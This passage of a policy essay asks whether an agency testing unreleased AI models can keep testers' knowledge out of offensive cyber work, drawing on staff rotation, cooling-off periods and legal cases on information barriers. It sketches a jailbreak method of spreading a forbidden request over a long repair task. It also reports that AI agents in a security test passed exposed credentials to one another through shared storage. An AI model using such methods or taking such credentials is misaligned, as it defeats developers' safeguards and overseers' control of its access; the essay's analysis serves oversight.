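Courts can still limit how broadly agencies use the argument. In 2016, a federal court in *Shapiro v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* rejected the FBI's policy of withholding all of its recent notes on how it had processed requests for investigative files. In 2017, the same court let the FBI withhold such notes case by case if releasing them could help someone assemble a mosaic, as Lawfare reported.

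The same problem would arise if an agency based a purpose limit on the mosaic effect. It could bar the analyst from offensive work for life on the grounds that anything she remembers might combine with something else. A developer could claim that any exploit she helped to build depended on pieces of information from its model. Neither claim could be refuted. One remedy would be to require anyone who makes such a claim to tell a cleared inspector what the sensitive conclusion is, which other pieces it needs, and how much harder it would be to reach without the disputed piece. Anyone could answer these questions in the switch example, but people often could not in real cases, so the requirement would reject some true claims.

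### What is left of the contrast

The mosaic effect also weakens limits on data. The five reports were records, and a log of who opened them would not have shown when a reader had enough information to work out the weak setting. So the mosaic effect doesn't by itself show that limits on knowledge are weaker than limits on data.

The remaining difference is what an organisation can do about it. The agency can list the reports it holds and have an AI system try to combine them before anyone releases one. It can pool its teams' logs and refuse the fifth report to anyone who has opened the other four. If it discovers the danger too late, it can at least find out who opened all five. An organisation can also use records to trace how information travelled by a route nobody planned. KC and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents left notes in a shared storage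 service, where agents working on other tasks found them and picked up exposed passwords and other credentials. OpenAI could describe this exchange afterwards.

These advantages apply only to records that the agency controls. Once the five reports are public, the agency cannot count their readers, just as it cannot list what the analyst remembers. Her knowledge almost always comes from restricted files, public sources and conversations, so even a complete log of the restricted files accounts for only part of it. If the log shows that she opened four of the five reports, she may still know what is in the fifth, because a colleague could have told her.

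## Staff who move between defensive and offensive work

The argument's fifth premise is that *rotation*, the movement of staff between defensive and offensive jobs, carries restricted knowledge with it. When the agency moves the analyst from testing models to attacking them, she brings everything she has learned, even if no files move with her. That is more than the single fact a colleague passes on by mentioning a report over lunch.

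An agency could make this premise false by keeping its testers out of offensive posts. The case for doing so depends on the purpose of rotation, how much dangerous knowledge moves with staff, and whether a shorter or narrower ban would work nearly as well.

### Why agencies rotate people

Defenders and attackers need similar skills. The NSA recruits for both with a single job advertisement. Offensive staff run operations against foreign networks, while defensive staff attack American government systems to find their weak points. Applicants for either side take the same networking test and need the same qualifications, and training from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, counts towards both. Even the defensive duties include keeping up with exploitation techniques to "engineer innovative exploitation solutions".

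Some staff build tools for both defence and offence. In another advertisement, NSA seeks engineers to develop "offensive and defensive capabilities" and offers some of them a place on a training programme. Such programmes usually last three years and include tours in different parts of the agency. According to NSA's *Full-Time Work With Full-On Training*, one of them teaches people to specialise in both "protection and exploitation". In a third advertisement, NSA promises trainees several assignments across its directorates. These assignments need not include a move from defence to offence, but a trainee who never made one would miss part of the agency's work.

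Senior staff do move between offensive and defensive work. Morgan Adamski was chief operating officer of the NSA's offensive cyber mission before she worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Morgan M. Adamski Appointed as Next Executive Director of USCYBERCOM* (2024). She later spent four years running the NSA centre that works with private companies on defence. In June 2024 she became the third most senior person at Cyber Command, the military's organisation for cyber operations. That post usually goes to an NSA official on loan, according to DefenseScoop's *US Cyber Command is getting a new No. 3* (2024), and the two organisations share a site and a leader. Her work at Cyber Command included adopting AI for both offensive and defensive operations, according to a biography in SANS's *SEC536*. Nothing suggests that she misused what companies had told her.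 Her career shows how an agency that values experience of both kinds of work will promote people who have it.

Rotation also makes staff better defenders, because someone who has broken into well-guarded networks knows which protections slowed her down. Rob Joyce led TAO and finished his 34 years at the NSA as its director of cybersecurity, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Rob Joyce*.

Finally, there are too few skilled people to staff two separate organisations easily. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, shares responsibility for the new AI tests with the NSA and the Treasury. But the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The less CISA can contribute, the more of the testing will probably fall to the NSA, which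 also conducts offensive operations. The June executive order also widens federal hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), but new recruits will take time to replace experienced staff.

### What the analyst takes with her

Suppose the agency interviews the analyst before she changes jobs and asks her to write down everything she learned that the purpose limit covers.

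She could list the flaws, perhaps six of them, each with the exact wording that got past the model's refusals. The developer may already have fixed them all. The agency could then forbid her new team to use them against any other model, and check the team's logs for the wording. This would be a fairly strong limit, because the list turns her knowledge back into a record.

She could list some of the methods too, such as spreading a forbidden request over a long repair job. But a method can still work after any one flaw is fixed. Suppose this one works on one new model in five. If she tries it on ten unrelated models, she has an 89 percent chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Most developers have never heard of her review, and they would all have to fix the general weakness in their models to make her method worthless.

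A ban on using the method is also harder to justify than a ban on using a flaw. If other testers have published the method, as they may have, the ban would stop only the analyst from using what any outsider could use. She can also pass the method on without mentioning the review. If she tells five colleagues on her new team to "try longer tasks", they will know the method without ever having seen a restricted file.

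She can't list what she learned in those three weeks, because she can't tell which of her good guesses come from them. The agency can keep that skill from an offensive team only by not assigning her to one.

### Mythos in defence and offence

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean several things, including ordinary use through a company's service, a copy on government computers, or security testing. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model under the new testing programme. He did say that people would always check the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, but that check applies to what the models produce and doesn't cover what the staff learn.

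The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for both defensive and offensive work. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), found that the agency was using versions of it "experimentally" to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One describes the second use more cautiously, as an evaluation of whether Mythos could find such weaknesses. In practice, the evaluation may differ little from an actual search, because a realistic test against a foreign network could produce a real way in.

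The NSA seems to have started with defence. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which cites the Financial Times, the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive use. Tom's Hardware reported from the same source that Anthropic has placed a handful of its engineers inside the NSA to help staff use and adapt the model. The Decoder added that it was unclear whether these engineers take part in active operations. They carry knowledge too, and some will presumably return to Anthropic knowing what the NSA wants from a model.

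These reports are about weaknesses that Mythos finds in computer networks, while the analyst's case is about weaknesses in the AI model itself. But people who use a model for months also learn a good deal about it. An operator who has run Mythos against military networks knows which instructions keep it on task and where it gives up, and she can use that knowledge against a foreign network the next day. If an AI system guards that network, she may also have a good idea of how to confuse it.

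None of this shows that the NSA broke a promise. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on two conditions, one on surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, and neither rules out foreign hacking. A developer that wanted its model tested only for defence would need a rule on what work the testers do next. No published rule, in the White House order or elsewhere, appears to restrict evaluators from moving to offensive posts, though the unpublished testing framework, a private agreement or an internal NSA policy could contain one.

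### Staff who leave

Staff also take their skills with them when they leave government. Joyce now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is security director at Nokia of America, and advises Microsoft and others. Adamski moved to the consulting firm PwC. Companies presumably hire them because of what they learned at the NSA, and nobody expects them to forget how attackers think. Most of this movement is good for defence.

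Three former members of the American intelligence services and military were senior managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates between 2016 and 2019, when it broke into computers for the Emirati government. In 2021 they agreed with the US Justice Department to pay about $1.7 million over their hacking work there. Press reports identified the company as DarkMatter, whose hacking operation had recruited former NSA staff.

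The case was based on the work they did, not on any secrets they remembered. American export law treated that work as a "defence service", which requires a government licence, and they had none. The department could therefore rely on contracts, warnings and the missing licence, without having to prove which of their techniques came from their old employers. The agreement also restricted which jobs they could take in future.

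### Barring lawyers from related work

Courts have handled the same difficulty for decades in commercial disputes. In a patent lawsuit, each side has to show confidential documents to the other side's lawyers, usually under an order to use them only for that lawsuit. This order limits the purposes for which the lawyers can use what they learn, and judges generally accept it as effective. That counts against the argument, because it suggests that a promise alone is enough in most cases.

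Judges make an exception for lawyers whose other work gives them a chance to use the information unintentionally. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's 2010 decision in *In re Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas and Total Bank Solutions, LLC*. A company called Island had sued Deutsche Bank over three patents on deposit-sweep services, a way of moving money between accounts. Island also had 19 related patent applications pending, at least 15 of them unpublished. A lawyer who had read the bank's confidential documents could word those applications to cover the bank's plans without copying anything, and perhaps without noticing.

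The bank therefore asked for a *patent prosecution bar*. Prosecuting a patent means preparing an application and arguing for it before the Patent Office. Anyone on Island's side who read the most sensitive documents would have to stay out of patent work on sweep services until some time after the lawsuit. A lower court imposed the bar on all of Island's trial lawyers except the lead lawyer, Charles Macedo. Under an interim order, though, he had to either leave the documents unread or give up such patent work until a year after the case ended.

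The Federal Circuit approved of such bars in principle. It quoted a 1980 ruling, which said it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information", however good a person's intentions. This was a judge's observation, not a research finding, but the experiments on judges and students largely support it.

The court then required whoever asks for a bar to show that four features of it reasonably match the risk. This test could be adapted to the analyst as follows.

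| Feature of the bar | Patent lawyers | The analyst (an illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Information that triggers it | New inventions and unreleased technology, but not ordinary financial data | How an unreleased model fails, but not its price or launch date |
| Work it forbids | Shaping the content or direction of patent applications | Choosing or building attacks |
| Subject it covers | The technology in the lawsuit | Models similar to the one she tested |
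| How long it lasts | In the interim order, the lawsuit plus one year | As long as her findings are likely to work elsewhere |

A party can still have an individual lawyer exempted from the bar, but it must prove that his patent work is unlikely to involve decisions in which he might inadvertently use the secrets, and that losing him would hurt his client more than such a mistake would hurt the opponent. The court said that a lawyer who only files paperwork or assigns staff poses little risk, while one who writes applications or decides what they should claim poses a great deal. A senior supervisor may fall in between, depending on how much he influences the direction of the work. By that reasoning, an agency that restricted only its analysts would miss a manager who had read their reports and now chose the targets.

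The court set aside the lower court's order and sent back the question of whether Macedo himself should be exempt, because the lower court did not seem to have full evidence about what his patent work involved. It also admitted that the balance is hard to strike, since the experience that makes a lawyer valuable to a client often also makes him a risk.

Hricik (2014), in *Is Litigation Counsel Who Also Engages in Competitive Decision-Making Wrong*, explains that a bar effectively makes the lawyer choose between seeing the secrets and doing the later work. If courts impose bars too readily, lawsuits cost more and clients lose well-qualified lawyers. An agency could offer the analyst the same choice before a review begins. She would at least know what work she was giving up, and the agency would not have to take that work away from her afterwards.

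### An executive kept out of his new job

A court can also temporarily bar someone from taking a job. In 1994 William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which had more than $500 million in annual revenue. He accepted a job at Quaker Oats, whose sports drink Gatorade far outsold PepsiCo's All Sport. He knew PepsiCo's prices, its marketing plans for 1995, and its "attack plans" for particular cities where it meant to spend extra money competing with its rivals. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with PepsiCo, and he promised to consult Quaker's lawyers if a decision involved PepsiCo's secrets.

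On December 15, 1994, a judge barred Redmond from his new job at Quaker through May 1995 and from ever using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. A federal appeals court upheld the order in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization. The trial judge had concluded that Redmond could not avoid relying on PepsiCo's plans unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". PepsiCo feared that Quaker would be able to anticipate its moves, not that Redmond would copy anything. The appeals court compared him to a player who joins the opposing team with the playbook just before a big game.

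The judge also didn't trust Redmond, who had misled his bosses about the new job. There would have been no practical way to check that he wasn't using the secrets, other than taking his word for it. The appeals court thought his behaviour might have had an innocent explanation, but deferred to the judge who had heard him testify. Because the ruling rests partly on doubts about Redmond's honesty, it gives less support for restricting an analyst whom everyone trusts.

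The ruling let PepsiCo protect its particular plans but not the general skills Redmond had acquired there, a distinction that fits the analyst's case. The court contrasted Redmond's case with two earlier ones, *Teradyne* and *AMP*, in which employers lost after complaining of little more than skilled people going to work for a competitor. The analyst's list of flaws is close to PepsiCo's attack plans, her skill is what the courts refused to protect, and her methods fall somewhere in between.

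Both rulings replace an uncheckable rule with one that anyone can check. PepsiCo could never have found out whether Redmond was thinking about its prices, but it could easily find out whether he had started work at Quaker. However, the order also kept him from many tasks at Quaker that had nothing to do with PepsiCo's secrets.

Many people have resisted the doctrine behind *PepsiCo*, which lawyers call *inevitable disclosure*. Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) noted that the court kept Redmond from working for a competitor even though he had never signed an agreement not to compete. FindLaw's *Ways to Keep Trade Secret Litigation From Becoming Inevitable* warned that the doctrine could tie employees to their employers. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine outright in 2002. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, courts cannot forbid someone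 to take a job, and they must base any conditions on the job on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows".

That phrase would defeat most claims against an honest analyst, who has done nothing more than know something. But the resistance is mainly about workers' freedom to earn a living, which matters less when an agency is choosing someone's next post within the agency. Redmond stood to lose months in a new job, whereas the analyst would stay on the payroll and work on something else.

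### How long a cooling-off period would have to last

The simplest such rule is a *cooling-off period*, a set time during which the analyst may not do offensive work. It helps if her knowledge goes out of date before the period ends. Some of Redmond's knowledge clearly didn't, because he could start at Quaker while PepsiCo's operating plan for 1995 and its three-year strategic plan were both still in force. The court may have thought that the first months mattered most.

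Exploit lifetimes in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study suggest how long knowledge of software flaws stays useful. A quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months, so more than three quarters still worked after one year. If exploits die at a steady rate, the share that survives a year is about 83 percent based on the 18-month figure, or about 87 percent based on the average life of 6.9 years. An agency would have to delay the analyst's move by nine and a half years for three quarters of the flaws she knows about to be dead.

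The sample is small and may be unusual, as Lawfare warned, and the study covers flaws that their finders kept secret. The analyst reports the flaws she finds, so the developer may fix the tested model within weeks. But nobody has warned the foreign developer of her new target, so the lifetimes of secret flaws are probably a better guide to how long flaws will last there.

AI is likely to shorten these lifetimes. Organisations with early access to Mythos had used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws by June 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware wrote that AI is breaking the custom of giving developers 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse to help check flaws and distribute repairs. These facts don't show how much faster repairs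 now reach users, since finding a flaw is only the first step. But the effect on a cooling-off period could be large. The table assumes a steady death rate for flaws, using RAND's average in the first row and hypothetical values in the others.

| Average life of a flaw | Still works after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 96% | 87% | 65% |
| 1 year | 78% | 37% | 5% |
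| 6 months | 61% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 37% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A year's wait removes most of the analyst's advantage from knowing about flaws if they last six months on average, but very little if they last as long as the ones RAND studied.

Some flaws will last longer than average. Infowarrior's *Rand*, a mailing-list copy of the study's main findings, describes "zombie" flaws, which no longer work on the latest version of a program but still work on older ones. AI models that anyone can download may be especially prone to such flaws, because their developer can release a repaired version but can't repair the copies that other people already have. If a foreign ministry runs a two-year-old copy, flaws from that time may still work on it.

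Faster repair has much less effect on the analyst's methods, and none on her skill. After a developer patches one exact wording, the analyst can still use the long repair job to find the next one, and AI may even help her search.

Each test also restarts the cooling-off period, so if the analyst tests a new model every four months, a one-year period never ends. The more models the NSA obtains for testing, the more its regular testers would in effect become permanent defenders. Under such a rule, the agency might do better to tell them this when it hires them.

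A delay also weakens the evidence of misuse, because it gives other people longer to find the same flaw. An exploit that appears a year after a review should make the inspector less suspicious than one that appears within three months. So the agency should treat a cooling-off period as a way to make flaws less useful, and still ask where an exploit came from after it ends.

### The objection that a ban weakens defence

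Defenders of rotation can reply that a ban would do more harm than the misuse it prevents. Testers who have never attacked a real target would miss weaknesses that a real attacker would find. Ambitious people would avoid testing if it closed off half of the agency's work. Those already in testing might leave for companies that pay more, where the agency would have even less say over how they use their knowledge.

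The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because the benefit and the danger mostly come from moves in opposite directions. Defence gains when people who have attacked foreign systems come to test American ones, as Joyce's career suggests. A defence-only rule becomes harder to keep when people who have tested a developer's model move to offensive work. An agency could therefore let staff move from offence to testing and restrict only moves the other way. This would somewhat weaken its offensive work, since attackers also learn from having defended, but the developer never agreed to help with that work.

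The points about careers are stronger. A rule that lets staff move in only one direction is unattractive to someone early in a three-year training programme, and even a one-year bar would take up a third of that time. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many testers would leave, so the size of the loss is a guess. The restriction would be hardest on a small team, where the two people who best understand AI models may be needed for both defensive and offensive work.

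A narrower bar, modelled on *Deutsche Bank*, would restrict the analyst much less. She could join an offensive team at once and attack routers or telephone networks, but not AI models similar to the one she had tested. Her manager could check this from the team's assignments if he knew which models were similar, but foreign developers don't always reveal what they built theirs from. When he can't tell, he would have to either keep her off a target that may be unrelated or let her work on one that may share the weakness.

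A permanent ban on all offensive work seems too broad for most analysts. A bar on related targets for a year or so is easier to defend if AI has made flaws short-lived, and the agency could extend it when a flaw is still unfixed. An analyst would still bring her skill to offensive work from the first day, and she could use her methods once the bar expired. A developer that won't accept this would have to ask for testers who never move to offensive work, and the agency would have to make that career attractive enough to keep them.

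## Barriers between teams and when they hold

Barring the analyst from a next job attacking related models doesn't keep her findings from the people who do that work. They might hear about the repair-job trick over lunch or from a manager who supervises both teams. To prevent that, an agency needs a *knowledge firewall*, a barrier meant to keep what one group knows from influencing another group's work. Banks, accountants and law firms have used such barriers for decades, usually calling them "Chinese walls" or "information barriers". The argument's sixth premise is that these barriers fail once someone has learned something.

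### A rule about what people may read next

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), turned the practice of financial firms into a rule that a computer can enforce. Suppose an adviser's firm holds files on three companies, Bank A, Oil A and Oil B. The two oil companies compete, so the firm puts them in one *conflict class* and Bank A in another. The system records which files the adviser has opened. It lets her open a new file only if she has already opened one on the same company, or has opened none in that company's conflict class.

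| The adviser asks for | She has already opened | The system's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oil A | nothing | allowed |
| Bank A | Oil A | allowed, because banks and oil companies don't compete |
| Oil B | Oil A, Bank A | refused |

If she had started with Oil B, the system would have blocked her from Oil A instead. Let x(f) be the conflict class of file f and y(f) its company. The system grants access to file r only if every file c she has already opened satisfies x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r).

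Information could still leak despite this rule. Suppose a second adviser has opened the files of Oil B and Bank A. If the first adviser pastes Oil A's drilling plans into a Bank A file, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody may write to one company's files after reading another company's, unless someone has disguised the information first. This rule is very restrictive, because the first adviser has read both Oil A's and Bank A's files and so can no longer write to either company's.

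Under these rules, a firm also needs at least as many advisers as there are companies in its largest conflict class. It needs more if too many of them start with the same company. For example, if they all open Oil A's files first, none of them may read Oil B's.

An agency could put its review of an unreleased model and its offensive files on similar models in one conflict class. Once the analyst had opened the transcript, the system would permanently deny her access to the offensive files. This has an advantage over the military approach that Brewer and Nash compare with theirs, which gives each person a clearance and a list of subjects she needs to know about. A manager who wants the analyst to fill in for a sick member of the offensive team needs to know what she has already opened, but a need-to-know list shows only what she may open now.

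However, the system tracks only which files a user has opened on it. An adviser who joined from Oil B last month may open Oil A's files, because the system has no record of what she learned at Oil B. If she meets the second adviser in the lift and tells him about Oil A's plans, the system doesn't record that either. The rule can keep one person from reading both sides' files, but it has no effect on what she remembers or says.

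### KPMG and Prince Jefri

An English lawsuit tested a barrier that had to contain what staff remembered and might tell each other. For 18 months between 1996 and 1998, the accountancy firm KPMG helped Prince Jefri Bolkiah, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a large legal dispute. According to the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), KPMG's staff learned what he owned, where it was, which companies held it and how he had paid for it. KPMG had 168 people work on his affairs and earned about £4.6 million.

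That work ended in May 1998. In July KPMG agreed to help trace money that had left the Brunei Investment Agency, a state fund the prince had chaired. The investigation could lead to civil or even criminal proceedings against him. KPMG did not tell him about it or ask for his consent.

KPMG did take precautions. Its solicitors held the paper records of the prince's case, and it deleted the electronic ones from its servers. The new team worked mostly in Brunei. In London it had its own file servers and a room with restricted access, in a different building from the department that had served the prince. Team members had to confirm that they held no confidential information about him, though 11 of the 50 or so had once worked on his affairs. Solicitors interviewed all of them and took sworn statements. They also reached 146 people from the earlier work, who said they had not discussed it outside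 their team. They could not trace 23 others who had left the firm.

KPMG had therefore controlled the records about as thoroughly as anyone could. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, still stopped the investigation work but let KPMG remain the fund's auditor. The prince did not have to show that anything had leaked. Lord Hope explained that after a leak it may be very difficult to prove how the information got out and who passed it to whom, so everything depends on the precautions taken beforehand.

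Lord Millett gave the main reasons, which a later judgment quotes at length. A firm in KPMG's position must show there is no real risk of the information reaching the people now working for the other side. Reasonable precautions are not enough if they don't work, and the court should assume that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm". KPMG had set up its barrier in a hurry inside a single department, and many people had rotated on and off both projects. Lord Millett thought an effective barrier had to be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm" and should not depend on sworn statements from the staff involved.

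CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) reports that the House of Lords contrasted KPMG with financial firms, where good practice requires standing barriers between separate departments. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that the separation the Lords had in mind extended to separate dining areas, and quoted a lawyer who thought such a barrier would be very hard to build within one department.

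### A barrier that a court accepted

Three months later another English judge approved a barrier, in the High Court case *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). Some 659 investors in the Lloyd's insurance market were suing their auditors, PKF. They had hired Frank Attwood and a few colleagues at the accountancy firm Robson Rhodes to help, and had discussed with them their tactics and the weaknesses of their case. In March 1999 Robson Rhodes announced plans to merge with PKF.

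One of the investors told the court that even "an innocent answer, or a silence" from Attwood's team could help PKF. The analyst would have the same difficulty. If an attacker asks her whether long repair jobs are worth trying and she says she can't discuss it, he learns something from her refusal.

The judge let the merger go ahead on conditions. PKF had to name everyone who had worked on the disputed audits or on defending the lawsuits. Until the lawsuits ended, Attwood and two colleagues could not work in the same premises as those people or have professional contact with them. The two groups could still meet at a Christmas party, because the judge thought a leak there was too unlikely to worry about. He also accepted that a firm could build a barrier for one occasion if it worked. He read Lord Millett as saying only that permanent barriers are more likely to work.

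Both courts assumed that the people who knew the secrets would remember them, and wanted a barrier between those people and everyone on the other side. The sixth premise is therefore too strong as worded. Although an agency can't make the analyst forget what she knows, it can separate the offensive team from her. The court predicted that Attwood's barrier would hold, but nobody seems to have checked afterwards whether it did.

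### What trading records reveal about banks

Bank loan officers learn secrets about the companies they lend to. European law lets the bank trade those companies' shares if its internal barriers keep the secrets from its traders. In *Know Your Customer* (2023, updated July 2026), the economists Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber tested these barriers in Germany.

The researchers combined official records of banks' trades with records of their loans, which supervisors had never linked. The data cover 47 banks, 618 listed companies and 39,994 company announcements between 2012 and 2017. They treated a bank as a company's main lender if it was the largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of the loans. For each announcement, they counted the shares each bank had bought, minus those it had sold, over the previous two weeks. They then compared the main lender's trading with that of other banks before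 the same announcement, and with its own trading in other companies in the same industry.

Main lenders bought more of their borrowers' shares before good news and sold more before bad news, especially when the announcement was unscheduled. A bank that trades at random has a 25 percent chance of being on the right side both before and after an announcement. Across all banks and announcements, the actual rate was 25.7 percent. Being a main lender raised a bank's chance by 6.2 percentage points for unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2 percent. The extra profit was roughly €400,000 per borrower per quarter, or twice that when the researchers compared a bank's trading in the same company during and outside the lending relationship.

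Banks lost their trading advantage once a lending relationship ended. Industry expertise, such as what a bank learns about carmakers by lending to them, should have outlasted the relationship, so it probably doesn't explain the advantage. Haselmann and colleagues also looked at announcements that involved two companies, such as a merger between a borrower and a company the bank did not lend to. Banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the second company's shares in the right direction around such news, but had no such edge around that company's other announcements.

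The information may have crossed the barrier without anyone stating it. Regulators require banks to manage risk centrally, so risk managers see both the loans and the trades. Suppose a bank's traders have bet against a company's shares, and a loan officer learns that someone is about to offer a high price for the company. If a risk manager tells the traders to reduce their bet, they can guess that good news is coming, even though the manager has not mentioned the takeover. Banks tended to close such bets before surprises at the companies they lent to, but private conversations would have produced the same pattern.

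Main lenders also appeared to conceal some of their trading. They built their positions through many small trades, and the pattern disappeared for announcements that moved prices by more than 10 percent. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions described in the German regulator's annual reports involved price moves of that size.

The leak was small per announcement. Before unscheduled good news, main lenders' extra purchases averaged 0.002 percent of a company's shares, or about €44,000 for an average-sized company in the sample.

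Other studies have found barriers that seem to hold. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, studied investment banks advising on takeovers and other deals, and found little evidence that the banks' clients or market-making desks traded on what the advisers knew. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, examined trading in the Israeli shekel by currency dealers and investment funds in the same banking groups. When a dealer made an exceptionally large trade, the funds on the other side of the barrier did not react. Funds in the same group with no barrier between them reacted strongly to one another's large trades, so the groups had a reason to share information and apparently did so where they could.

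Lee and colleagues suggest that the German result may differ because it covers years when the American rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis were still taking effect. This is probably only part of the explanation, since European law governs the German barriers. The barriers also differ. American regulators can punish a banking group for a weak barrier even if nobody has misused information, and the staff behind it typically have separate entrances and monitored communications. Currency information also loses its value within days, while German banks began building positions up to four weeks before an announcement.

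### Detecting a leak in offensive cyber work

Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, proposed that regulators use trading statistics to expose failed barriers, because the statistics can rule out skill and coincidence. This is possible because every trade has a date, a price and an owner. But by the standard sample-size formula, an auditor would need about 400 trades to have an 80 percent chance of telling a success rate of 31.9 percent from one of 25.7 percent.

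An agency's logs could supply similar data, with the number of attempts before a break-in replacing profit and the start of a defensive review replacing the loan. An inspector could check whether the offensive team began to need fewer attempts only against models related to the one under review, and only after the review began. If the team improved equally against unrelated models, skill would be the better explanation. For a team that attacks 20 AI models a year, the inspector would need 20 years of logs to detect an effect as small as the banks', but could detect a large one much sooner.

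The inspector could also test for leaks by adding an invented weakness to the review's files, such as an odd phrase that supposedly gets past the model's refusals, and warning the developer that it is false. The offensive team almost certainly wouldn't try that phrase by chance, so a single appearance in its logs would be strong evidence of a leak. This test would catch people who pass on exact wording, but not someone who tells a colleague to "try longer tasks", and it would work less well once staff expected it.

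Both methods need someone who can see both the review and the attack. The owner of a foreign model may notice an attack but won't know about the review, while the developer knows about the review but doesn't see the attack. In Germany, two public bodies each held half of the evidence for years before researchers combined it. With an agency, both halves are secret, so only an inspector with access to both could combine them.

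### Clean rooms

Software companies use a stricter kind of barrier to copy what a product does without copying its code. One team studies the product and writes a specification of its behaviour. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification. If anyone sues, the company can show who was on each team and which documents passed between them.

*NEC v. Intel*, a 1989 federal decision in California, shows how useful the second team's work can be as evidence. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. An NEC engineer had studied Intel's code before writing his own, so NEC could not claim ignorance of it. For the trial, NEC had an outside engineer write microcode for the same task in a clean room. His version also had similarities to Intel's, and the judge took this as strong evidence that the similarities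 came from the task. He ruled that NEC had not infringed. The clean room served as a comparison group, much like an AI system that searches for a weakness without having seen the defensive files.

AI has made such rewriting much faster. The programmer Simon Willison noted in March 2026 that coding agents can do in hours a version of what used to take teams of engineers weeks or months. His example was chardet, a widely used program that works out which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Its longtime maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude Code and released the new version under a much looser licence (Corbet 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

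Pilgrim objected that this was not a clean room because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original code (*Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*, 2026). Ronacher (2026), a programmer who had wanted the licence changed and calls himself biased, replied that Blanchard had pointed the AI only at the program's interface and tests. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reported that a plagiarism checker found an average similarity of 0.04 percent between the new code and the old. Willison (2026) quoted Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current version of the original licence, as seeing no basis for requiring the old terms, since nobody had identified protected material carried over into the new code. Nobody had taken legal action by March 13 (*License Laundering with a Large Language Model*, 2026).

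Blanchard had maintained the old code for more than a decade. The AI model had probably been trained on it, because chardet had been public for 20 years and training data includes a lot of public code. If so, keeping the old files out of the AI's working folder did not make the AI equivalent to a team that had never seen them.

Copyright law may allow this, because it protects the way someone wrote a program and not the ideas behind it. A similarity of 0.04 percent is therefore a good defense against a charge of copying, but a poor one against a charge of breaking a purpose limit, because the analyst could write an attack that shares no line with the transcript and still uses the trick.

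For the same reason, an agency can't adopt the clean room unchanged. The specification carries ideas from one team to the other, so one that read "spread the request over a long repair job" would itself be the leak. The agency could still use a second team whose members can prove they never saw the restricted material, and keep every document that reaches them, but those documents would have to leave out the findings.

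### Four conditions for a barrier

These cases suggest that a barrier is most likely to hold, and outsiders are most likely to find out if it doesn't, when four conditions are met. Different people work on each side from the start. Anything that crosses the barrier goes through a narrow, recorded channel. An outsider can inspect the second team's work. Somebody has both the right and a reason to complain.

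| Case | Separate people | Narrow, recorded channel | Results open to inspection | Someone to complain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Not entirely | No | Hardly | The prince | Court stopped the work |
| Robson Rhodes | Yes, after the merger | Professional contact banned | Hardly | The investors | Court accepted the barrier |
| German banks | Separate desks, shared risk managers | No | Yes, to regulators | Rarely anyone | Information leaked |
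| NEC's clean room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intel | Judge relied on it |
| chardet | No | Partly | Yes, the code is public | Pilgrim | Unresolved in March 2026 |

An agency that tests AI models could meet the condition on *separate people* at the working level by naming its testers before a review begins, keeping them in their own building, and temporarily barring them from related offensive work. Separation is harder at the top because the NSA's director decides which models the testing programme covers and also leads Cyber Command, which puts the director in the position of a bank's risk manager. If the director assigns ten people to a foreign model soon after a review of a similar one, those people may guess that the foreign model has a weakness. Someone outside the director's chain of command could choose the targets that resemble reviewed models, but that would take away part of the director's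 job.

A *narrow channel* is harder to keep when defenders need to know about a weakness quickly. The agency has to warn the developer, and perhaps other departments that use the model. It could do this in numbered written reports, each with a list of recipients that excludes offensive staff. Once the agency publishes a warning, attackers may read it too, and the barrier no longer serves a purpose for that weakness.

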